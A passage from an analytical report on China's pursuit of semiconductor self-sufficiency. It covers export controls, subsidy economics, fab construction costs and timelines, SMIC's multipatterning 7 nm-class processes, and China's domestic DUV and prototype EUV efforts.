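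Beijing's latest Five-Year Plan gives mixed evidence about its priorities. According to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), the plan plays down earlier goals of chip dominance, mentions AI more than 50 times in 141 pages and treats advanced chips as one part of a larger computing system. But Chan noted that it also calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through export controls, particularly in semiconductors, and he compared the chip effort to the Manhattan Project. Both accounts can be true if Beijing no longer seeks the best chip for its own sake but still wants a supply that nobody can cut off.

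### Power over other supplies

A country can also protect itself by making others depend on it. Asterisk notes that Beijing has used its dominance in processing rare earth metals to threaten or punish other countries since 2010. Yao counts a ban on rare earth exports to the United States among China's "trump cards" in an interview translated in Sinification's *PKU Economist Yao Yang on US-China Tech War and China's Economy*. Lu proposes doing the same with older chips. He writes that if Washington withholds the 20% of chips that are advanced, China should withhold the other 80%, which American carmakers would find too expensive to replace with advanced ones.

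China already has much of the capacity for this. Rhodium Group put China's share of world legacy-chip production at about 31% at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015, and cited a TrendForce forecast that its share of capacity would reach 39% by 2027. Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* compares the strategy to Mao's principle of using the countryside to encircle the cities. In 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, Beijing stopped the firm's exports from China. SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025) cites the case as a sign of how heavily European manufacturers rely on Chinese output.

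Beijing may not have planned China's strength in older chips. Analysts in Fortune (2024) describe it as a by-product of other policies. They say China's goal was advanced chips, but American restrictions kept its chipmakers from getting the tools to make them. The strategists also do not present older chips as a substitute for advanced ones. He Pengyu, whose article Sinification translated in January 2025, wants China to use its older chips to retaliate while it continues to develop advanced ones.

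### The American version of the bet

Some Americans want to sell China good chips so that it won't bother making its own. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes this as part of an effort to bring American competition into Huawei's home market. Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar and a supporter of the plan, was no longer sure it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said. He thought China was doing so because it wanted independence in semiconductors, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which carried the same story.

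*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, makes a similar case for renting. The columnist argues that letting Chinese developers use chips in offshore data centres drew their business away from Chinese fabs and possibly let Washington see what the developers were doing.

Rhodium Group also modelled the opposite of strict enforcement, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the bet could cost. The figures are the American lead in computing power in 2030:

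| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| China rents American computing power through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 times | 5 times |

In the best case for selling American chips to China, access would keep Chinese production growing slowly, while strict controls would make it grow fast. The American lead in computing power would then be 5 times under either policy, so Washington would gain revenue and perhaps some influence, but not a larger lead. If Chinese production grew at the same rate either way, access would shrink the lead from 17 times to 5 with slow growth, or from 5 to 3 with fast growth.

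Another problem with the bet is that China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington can credibly threaten to cut off the supply, and that threat is the best reason for China to build its own chips. Chinese readers understand this. Global Times' *China ‘isn't buying’ Nvidia chips. Why are some Americans so rattled?* describes H200 sales as a plan to lock Chinese companies into American technology and slow the development of Chinese chips.

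### What security is worth

The main objection to all five arguments is that a buyer has reason to pay extra for security if its supplier may cut it off. Xi (2021) warned in a May 2018 speech, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, that core technologies might not be for sale when China needed them. Companies have reached the same conclusion. The chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, says in Global Times' *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic* that the company went to great trouble to train its models on domestic chips so that nobody could hold it hostage. Beijing has encouraged companies to avoid the H200 even though Washington now allows its sale, according to a January 2026 South China Morning Post editorial.

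Building a chip industry at a loss is rational when

chance of a cut-off × loss it would cause > extra cost of building

China's spending on its own chips can be judged like fire insurance, by weighing its cost against the expected loss from a cut-off. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that Beijing was backing its chipmakers with incentives of up to $70 billion. Huang puts the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. If the chips are worth twice what buyers there would pay for them, losing them would cost China a net $50 billion a year, or $250 billion over a five-year cut-off. Spending $70 billion to avoid that loss would be worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off were above 28%.

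But a trailing domestic industry would replace only part of what China lost. If it replaced half, the break-even chance of a cut-off would rise to 56%. If it replaced a quarter, the subsidy would not pay even if a cut-off were certain. However, some of the $70 billion would pay for lasting skills, and the $250 billion leaves out military needs and the freedom to defy Washington. These figures are too rough to settle the question, but they show which facts matter most. After the H20 ban and the November 2026 rule on renting, a cut-off from the best AI chips is no longer in much doubt. Renting is the cheapest option but the least secure, because access can end overnight, while chips China has already bought keep working for years.

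Individual companies have much less reason than the state to pay for this insurance, since most of the benefit goes to others. Lu recalls that when the Shanghai firm AMEC made China's first chip-etching machines, mainland chipmakers would not buy them, and AMEC found its first real market in Taiwan. Chinese chipmakers turned to domestic equipment only after American sanctions hit them.

Washington is also less likely to cut China off because it fears China would retaliate by restricting rare earths and older chips. That reduces China's need to make its own advanced chips as insurance, but doesn't remove it.

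The calculation is consistent with a narrower version of the third view, in which China makes AI chips but doesn't try to match Nvidia. Suppose a cut-off is certain, the first $35 billion replaces half of the lost value, and the next $35 billion replaces only another tenth. The first $35 billion saves China $125 billion, but the second saves only $25 billion, less than it costs. Yao's worry about waste is mostly about the second kind of spending. He says China built its atomic bomb and its satellites without regard for cost, which is acceptable in a few key areas but would be a "spectacular waste" if every level of government worked that way.

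## What a chip factory costs and how long it takes to build

How much chipmaking $70 billion buys depends on how much of the work others have already done. People who say China would have to build an industry "from scratch" may mean one of three things. A chipmaker that already runs a process can build another factory and fill it with machines ordered from abroad, which takes about four years and, for the most advanced chips, $25 billion to $35 billion. A new company can order the same machines and license a process, but it then has to learn to run that process. It needs about as much money and may never find enough customers. A country can also try to make the machines itself. No country makes a complete set, and the hardest one took ASML and its partners more than twenty years to develop.

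### A new building for a known process

TSMC took about four years to go from announcing its campus in Phoenix, Arizona, to volume production there, even though it knew the process, could buy any machine it wanted and had Apple and Nvidia as customers. It announced the campus in 2020 as a $12 billion project, and the first fab entered volume production in late 2024 on a 5 nm-class process, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Construction alone took up to three years, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which draws on Taiwan's Commercial Times.

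TSMC now builds faster, and has brought mass production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Hartware attributes the faster pace to TSMC's experience with local suppliers and regulators, and says the company has cut construction time abroad from about six quarters to four or five. On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth phase. By then TSMC planned to spend $265 billion on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Washington had contributed up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

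Construction is only part of the wait. TSMC has applied for a tax break on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* gives the spending schedule from the filing:

| Year | Buildings | Machinery and equipment | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.73 billion | none | construction starts |
| 2028 | $2.59 billion | none | |
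| 2029 | $5.28 billion | $0.65 billion | |
| 2030 | none | $9.05 billion | |
| 2031 | none | $3.36 billion | commercial production starts |
| 2032 | none | $0.96 billion | full operation |
| Total | $8.60 billion | $14.02 billion | |

TSMC has not committed to the site. Still, the schedule suggests why a government can't speed up a fab much by providing the money early. The building has to come first, and most of the equipment spending occurs in a single year, just before production starts.

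The $22.6 billion may also be too little. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm-class production line handling about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* gives the same range for one 2 nm fab. Fabs for older processes cost far less. SMIC budgeted $2.35 billion for a fab in Shenzhen that would process 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above, according to Enki AI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*. The 2 nm line costs 21 to 30 times as much per wafer of monthly capacity. The node is therefore a better guide than the number of wafers to how difficult a newly announced Chinese fab will be.

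### A new company with somebody else's process

Japan made about half the world's chips in the late 1980s and makes about a tenth now. Its government and a group of large companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips and return the country to the frontier. Rapidus gets its process from IBM, which had already built a 2 nm prototype, and its lithography machines from ASML. It opened a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. It plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, at 6,000 wafers a month, and to reach about 25,000 a month within a year, about six years after its founding.

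Tom's Hardware puts the total investment Rapidus needs at around ¥4 trillion, or about $25 billion. Most of it comes from the state, whose support should pass ¥3 trillion by the end of fiscal 2027, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). In October 2026, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reported that the industry ministry planned to invest another ¥400 billion over the three years through fiscal 2029. Rapidus raised ¥167.6 billion from 32 private companies, including Honda, three big Japanese banks and IBM's Japanese arm (Rapidus, 2026), or about one yen for every 18 from the government. The ministry also holds a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions. In fiscal 2027 and 2028, it will pay for buildings and machines and give them to Rapidus in return for stock.

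Rapidus has money and a licence but not enough customers. It said in February 2026 that it was talking to more than 60 companies. In October it still needed to sign some up before production started, according to a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026). An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that his company already used TSMC and could not move everything to Rapidus, because it would have no way back if the project failed. A government official said that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded. Finding customers is less of a problem for a Chinese foundry, since export controls leave many Chinese chip designers with no alternative.

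China's best-known attempt to start a leading foundry went much worse. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, was registered in November 2017 and broke ground in early 2018. It promised 30,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, with 7 nm to follow, and planned to spend 128 billion yuan. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reports that 112.3 billion yuan of that never arrived. HSMC relied on a little-known research firm, even younger than itself, for its technology. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, as chief executive, and two engineers told the South China Morning Post that they had joined mainly because of him.

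In 2019 a court froze HSMC's rights to part of its site after a contractor complained of unpaid bills. That December its managers held a ceremony to celebrate buying a DUV machine from ASML, then pledged the machine to a local bank for a loan of more than 500 million yuan, according to South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors*. Chiang left in June 2020 and called his time there a "nightmare". The Wuhan government took the company over late that year, and in February 2021 the new managers told the remaining staff, more than 240 people, to resign. HSMC never made a chip. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, which translates a Chinese investigation that is no longer online, calls the company a complete scam.

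HSMC's failure is better evidence about local governments than about Chinese engineers. The district government put up 200 million yuan, while the private owner never paid the 1.8 billion it had promised, and nobody seems to have checked. More than ten other state-backed chip projects failed in the same two years. But SMIC already owned about ten machines of the kind HSMC pawned, according to Caixin, and it was making 7 nm chips in quantity by 2023. Unlike HSMC, SMIC had two decades of experience running fabs and continued state funding.

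### Making the machines as well

EUV lithography is the best-documented example of how long it takes to develop a new chipmaking machine. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML hired the physicist Jos Benschop to start its programme in 1997, and in 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype. The prototypes shipped in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and the first production machine in 2013. The first product with chips made this way, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Benschop had once predicted volume production by 2006, and he later admitted he was wrong by thirteen years.

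ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Before ASML joined, Intel had organised an American consortium that spent over $270 million in six years to rescue government laboratory work on EUV. ASML also paid $2.5 billion for Cymer, the Californian firm that developed the light source, and gave its three largest customers a 23% stake in return for their investment in 2012. By 2014, on some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). These sums overlap, so they can't be added together.

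$20 billion is less than the price of one 2 nm fab. Time and know-how were scarcer than money. Nikon, one of the world's leading lithography firms, gave up its own EUV programme around 2013. The light source held ASML back for years because the machine needed 250 watts of EUV light to print 125 wafers an hour. TSMC's engineers then worked alongside ASML's until the machine could handle 500 wafers a day for a month.

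A latecomer would probably need less time than ASML did because it knows that 13.5 nm light from tin works and can skip the years researchers spent on other wavelengths. It can also hire people who built the existing machines and study older ones. However, it would have to replace many of ASML's roughly 5,000 suppliers. China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine, but Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a version fit for high-volume production is unlikely within ten years.

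Lithography machines are also only one of the many kinds of machine a chip factory needs. According to Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025), Beijing's self-sufficiency target now covers the whole supply chain, including materials such as photoresist and very pure silicon wafers, and China is unlikely to reach it soon.

### What China has spent

The central government pays for much of the effort through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, from 2014, and 204.1 billion in its second, together a little over $50 billion. Enki AI puts the third round, from May 2024, at $47.5 billion. The first round paid for basic manufacturing capacity, and the second for a supply chain that could reach advanced processes. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor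 push* says the third is meant to make that supply chain independent of foreign suppliers, including for tools. Local governments had also set up funds worth more than 300 billion yuan by 2021.

These funds total nearly $150 billion, which matches the New York Times' estimate of what the Chinese government has spent on chips. The match is probably a coincidence, since a fund's size is the money it raised, not the money it spent, and the funds leave out tax breaks. According to Tom's Hardware, $150 billion may be far too low for the whole effort because it excludes companies' own spending. The bank UBS expects Chinese and foreign firms to spend about $280 billion on fab equipment in China from 2022 to 2028, or about $40 billion a year.

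TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and at that rate it would spend $150 billion in about two and a half years. TSMC spends most of its money on advanced logic chips, while China also has to pay for memory, chip design, packaging, older processes and toolmaking. *四季度量价齐升有望延续，华虹宏力、中芯国际股价齐涨* (张, 2026) reports that the industry body SEMI puts world spending on equipment for 300 mm wafers at $149 billion in 2026. So if UBS is right, China buys roughly a quarter of the world's chipmaking equipment but makes very few of the world's most advanced chips.

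Much of that equipment comes from abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought almost no fab equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer. SMIC's depreciation, the share of past equipment purchases that it records as a cost each year, is set to rise by about 30% in 2026. Strong demand should still raise its gross margin by about five percentage points, to 26%.

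Tom's Hardware concludes that more money cannot develop China's chip industry any further, because advanced lithography takes decades of accumulated experience. For EUV machines, this fits what happened to Nikon. It is too strong for the whole industry, since a second Chinese foundry was preparing its own 7 nm process within weeks of the article's most recent evidence.

### The plan for 100,000 wafers

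In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China wanted to raise its output of advanced chips, at 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm, from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The Reuters summary published by ARY News, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), does not say what period each wafer count covers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets the figures as wafers per month, the usual measure. The plans come from unnamed sources, and Nikkei itself doubted that production could grow that much, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

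Estimates of China's starting capacity differ. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's reading, UBS put the whole country at 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, including 22 nm and 28 nm lines, which would leave far fewer at 7 nm. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with wafers made. The plan would require China to grow fivefold in two years if it started from 20,000 wafers a month, but only to roughly double from 45,000, which SemiAnalysis already expected SMIC to come close to doing.

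At the price of a 2 nm line, adding the 80,000 wafers a month needed for the nearer target would cost roughly $100 billion to $140 billion, and adding the 500,000 needed for the 2030 target would cost $625 billion to $875 billion. A 7 nm line without EUV machines should cost much less. If it costs a third as much, the nearer target would take $33 billion to $47 billion, about a year of China's total equipment spending. The 2030 target would take $210 billion to $290 billion, about as much as UBS expects all firms in China to spend on every kind of fab equipment in seven years. China could pay for the nearer target if it could get the machines, but the 2030 target looks aspirational.

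What happened during 2026 was modest by comparison:

- In February, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the equipment to go with them, so that some could not form production lines that year. He expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026, counting all its processes.
- In March, Reuters sources said Huali, a foundry in the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7 nm process with Huawei's help and planned a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, according to Business Standard's *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*. Hua Hong's listed company finished buying Huali in the third quarter, as Feng (2026), in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*, reports.
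- In July, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design.
- In August, SMIC reported adding 8,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and was considering further equipment, but for older chips, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).
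- In November, Zhao said the industry expected a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

None of these reports gives a current figure for advanced wafers, so outsiders can't easily check the target. Companies have announced additions that fall far short of 80,000 wafers a month, though Huawei's own fabs, about which little is public, could make up some of the difference.

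### What poor yields add to the bill

A fab's price means little until it is spread over the chips that work. Take $30 billion, the middle of the range for a 2 nm-class line with 20,000 wafers a month, and assume the line runs full for five years, after which the owner has written off the equipment:

20,000 wafers × 60 months = 1.2 million wafers

$30 billion ÷ 1.2 million = $25,000 per wafer

That covers only the building and the machines. Silicon, chemicals, electricity, wages, memory and packaging all come on top. The next step is to divide by the number of working dies, using the dies per wafer and the yields from the simple defect formula:

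| Die area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Capital cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 | $500 |
| 400 mm² | 12% | 143 | 17 | about $1,460 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 | about $3,200 |

If the yield of a 400 mm² die fell from 35% to 12%, each working die would cost nearly three times as much. The formula gives a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die, and a working die of that size costs more than six times as much as the 400 mm² die at 35%, although it uses only twice the silicon. The 35% may be slightly high for SMIC. Morgan Stanley put the yield of SMIC's 7 nm process at about 30% in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*.

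The dollar figures would be lower for a real Chinese 7 nm line, which costs less than a 2 nm one, but the ratios would stay the same because the cost of the wafer cancels out. The ratios would change if the fab didn't run full. At 25,000 wafers a month, Rapidus's ¥4 trillion works out at about $17,000 a wafer over five years. If customers filled only a quarter of the line, it would be about $68,000. SMIC used 97% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but the machines that Zhao said were waiting for other machines cost money and produce nothing.

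A government can afford to make chips even at a low yield. At these prices, the two logic dies in each Ascend 950 would together cost the factory about $1,000 at a 35% yield and $2,900 at 12%. For a million chips, the lower yield adds $1.9 billion, which is small compared with incentives of up to $70 billion. The lost output is harder to replace. At 12%, the same line makes about a third as many chips, and a foundry that cannot freely buy lithography machines cannot just build two more lines to compensate.

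## Making dense chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so a wafer of its 7 nm-class chips has to go through lithography many more times than it would with EUV. SMIC also can't freely buy more of the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so the extra passes limit how many dense chips it can make and how dense they can get. Chinese toolmakers are trying to build the machines SMIC lacks, while Huawei is trying to reduce the need for them by stacking one layer of transistors on another.

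### Getting four lines from one

The formula for line width gave about 43 nm for a single DUV exposure. A circuit also needs gaps between its lines, so engineers usually measure pitch, the width of one line plus one gap. Lines and gaps of 43 nm have a pitch of 86 nm, and a well-tuned immersion machine can get slightly below 80 nm. The tightest layers of SMIC's latest process have a pitch of about 32 nm.

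One way to halve the pitch is to print every other line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the rest in the gaps. The second exposure has to land exactly halfway between the existing lines. If the lines and gaps are 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm off, one gap will be 24 nm and the next 16 nm. Wires that are too close together leak current or short out.

Self-aligned patterning avoids most of that problem:

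1. The fab prints a set of temporary ridges at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin, even film that covers the tops and sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it on the sides.
4. It dissolves the ridges, so that two thin walls remain for each one, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

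Repeating steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new ridges gives four lines for each original ridge. This turns a 128 nm pitch, which a DUV machine prints easily, into a 32 nm pitch.

The thickness of the film sets the spacing between the lines, so the fab doesn't have to align one half of them with the other. But the method makes only long parallel lines. To turn them into a circuit, the fab needs more exposures to cut the lines, and these must be aligned with them. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC now seems to expose some layers up to four times.

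### What the extra passes cost

For illustration, an immersion machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 115,000 exposures a month. That is enough for about 2,900 wafers if each needs 40 exposures, but only about 2,300, a fifth fewer, if a denser process needs 50.

Yield falls too, because each pass involves coating, exposing, etching and cleaning, and any of these steps can leave a particle or damage a line. If the ten extra passes added 0.05 defects per square centimetre to the 0.26 estimated earlier for SMIC, the simple yield formula would give a drop from 70% to 65% for a 137 mm² phone die, and from 35% to 29% for a 400 mm² AI die. Combined with the lost machine time, this would mean about a third fewer working AI dies from each lithography machine.

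Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" in the phone chip made on SMIC's newest process, particularly because its wires are so closely spaced. An industry official told The Korea Herald that it isn't economical for a chipmaker to use several exposures to match one from an EUV machine. That is true for a company that has to compete with TSMC on price, but SMIC mostly doesn't, because its customers for these chips can't buy from TSMC.

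### Inside the Kirin 9030

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. It was shipping N+1 chips by 2022, and Huawei returned to making its own phone processors on N+2 in 2023. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and found that the process fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

Six months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and compared it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The fins in the table are the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor.

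| Layer | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | 34 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Lowest layer of wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | 57 nm | double patterning |
| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | about 40 nm | double patterning |

The fourth layer of wires has a pitch of 44 nm, which is also too tight for one exposure. From the fifth layer up, the pitch is 80 nm or more, which SMIC can print in a single exposure. The lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to quadruple patterning.

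SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6 and about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. N+3 is denser than N6 partly because its lines are finer and partly because SMIC puts the contact that switches a transistor directly on top of it, instead of off to the side as on N6, which makes each cell shorter. N+3 and N6 both also save space by giving each transistor only two fins and narrowing the break between neighbouring cells.

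The lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which are made on Intel's 18A process and have a wire pitch of 36 nm. But 18A moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front, and its densest cells still hold about 60% more transistors per square millimetre than SMIC's.

Huawei trails by much more in efficiency. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or about 5.4 times as much per watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and part from SMIC's process, and the teardown can't fully separate the two. Even Apple's M1 core from 2020 is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. Ahmad and Wagner found only one kind of logic cell in the Kirin. On N6, designers can also use a larger cell with three fins per transistor, which drives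 more current, in the parts of a chip that limit its speed.

These results are for phone chips. TechInsights had doubts about large AI dies because of DUV's limits and because N+3 was new. Practice can fix the problems of a new process, and Huawei's Ascend chips avoid part of the difficulty by using smaller dies. The number of passes per wafer is harder to reduce and will probably rise in the next process.

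### How much further DUV can go

Ahmad and Wagner estimated what two further generations, N+4 and N+5, might look like. SMIC has not published these designs. Transistor density rises as logic cells get shorter and transistor gates get closer together, so the table gives cell height and gate pitch. The N+2 density is scaled from its cell size.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
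|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 |
| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 |
| N+4 (estimate) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 |
| N+5 (estimate) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 |

N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5, which entered production in 2020. SMIC would have to tighten the third layer of wires to about 35 nm, which needs quadruple patterning, and perhaps tighten the second layer too. For N+5, it would probably have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. That means thinning the wafer and aligning new structures to transistors on the other side. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible on its own, but they expect the combination to be slow and expensive, with less room for error. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

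According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group because the government told it to. Sanctions aimed only at SMIC will matter less if other Chinese fabs have both the know-how and the machines to run these processes.

### Domestic DUV machines

Huawei promotes its newest phone processor as free of American technology. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026) reports that SMIC still makes such chips with ASML's immersion machines and with equipment that Applied Materials and Lam Research sold before the October 2022 controls.

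In July 2026, ASML's shares fell 8.4% in a day on news that a Chinese state-owned company had begun producing lithography machines. They are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the type SMIC already uses. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Money.bg, a Bulgarian business site, puts the machines' basic capability at 28 nm, though a fab could in principle go lower with multipatterning.

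The company aimed to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling*. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. The Chinese machines fall short of ASML's in quality and performance, and still contain some critical parts from Japan. Late deliveries from domestic suppliers have delayed production. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are due to receive the first Chinese machines.

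Twenty machines that worked as well as ASML's could expose 58,000 wafers a month with 40 exposures each, at the rate in the earlier example. But multipatterning requires machines to place each cut consistently within a few nanometres, which is harder than printing a 28 nm chip. The early machines will probably be more useful on undemanding layers, which would free SMIC's ASML machines for the difficult ones. They would also be a fallback if Washington stopped ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold to China.

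### The EUV prototype

Domestic EUV would remove most of the extra passes, but China is much further from having it. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. They finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Jacobs' summary of the report, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

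The prototype generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the Reuters report. Its builders included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and they used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at auction. About 100 young engineers take apart DUV and EUV components and try to reproduce them while cameras record their desks. The team made the prototype much larger than ASML's machines to get more light out of it.

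Beijing wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Commercial machines that a fab can run all day would come later. ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to the first product containing chips made with EUV. At that pace, China would get from its 2025 prototype to the same stage in 2038, or in about 2031 if it went twice as fast. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, was talking about high-volume machines when he expressed his doubts, so they are compatible with the 2030 estimate for working chips.

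Part of the difficulty is the light source. In autumn 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited an EUV source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Like ASML's, it hits tin droplets with a laser. The company claims it produces more than 15 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines have had sources of about 250 watts since 2018 or 2019. Langdao didn't switch its source on at the fair, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

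The 15 watts may also overstate the power a lithography machine could use. ASML measures power where the light leaves the source and enters the rest of the machine. Langdao probably measured it at the glowing tin, which radiates in every direction, so a mirror would catch only some of the light. Langdao's specifications are consistent with this, since a 1,000-watt laser that converts 2% of its energy into EUV light produces 20 watts at the tin. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. At that ratio, 15 watts would print seven or eight an hour, even if all of it reached the rest of the machine.

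ASML and its light-source subsidiary Cymer took about six years to raise the power of their EUV source from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. Langdao expects to need three to five years to bring a low-power source to market. Its staff said that 90% of the parts were domestic, and that Chinese versions of the rest existed but were less stable than the imported parts, which the company couldn't get, according to 世界新聞網's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早* (2026). Researchers can still use a weak source to test photoresists or look for defects in masks, and China needs to develop both the photoresists and the masks before an EUV machine would be much use.

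Optics are at least as hard. An EUV mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, and the light reflects about ten times, including once off the mask, before it reaches the wafer. That leaves 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the light. If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would get through, and the source would have to be about twice as powerful. The mirrors must also have almost exactly the right shape, or the image blurs. Reuters' sources said that the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025, but that its mirrors were still much less accurate than Zeiss's.

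### Folding logic into two layers

Huawei's approach is to stack layers of circuitry. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He Tingbo (2026), who runs Huawei's chip business, describes a method the company calls LogicFolding. Designers split a circuit between two pieces of silicon, which the factory bonds face to face. Signals cross between the layers where small copper pads on one piece join directly to pads on the other, a technique called hybrid bonding.

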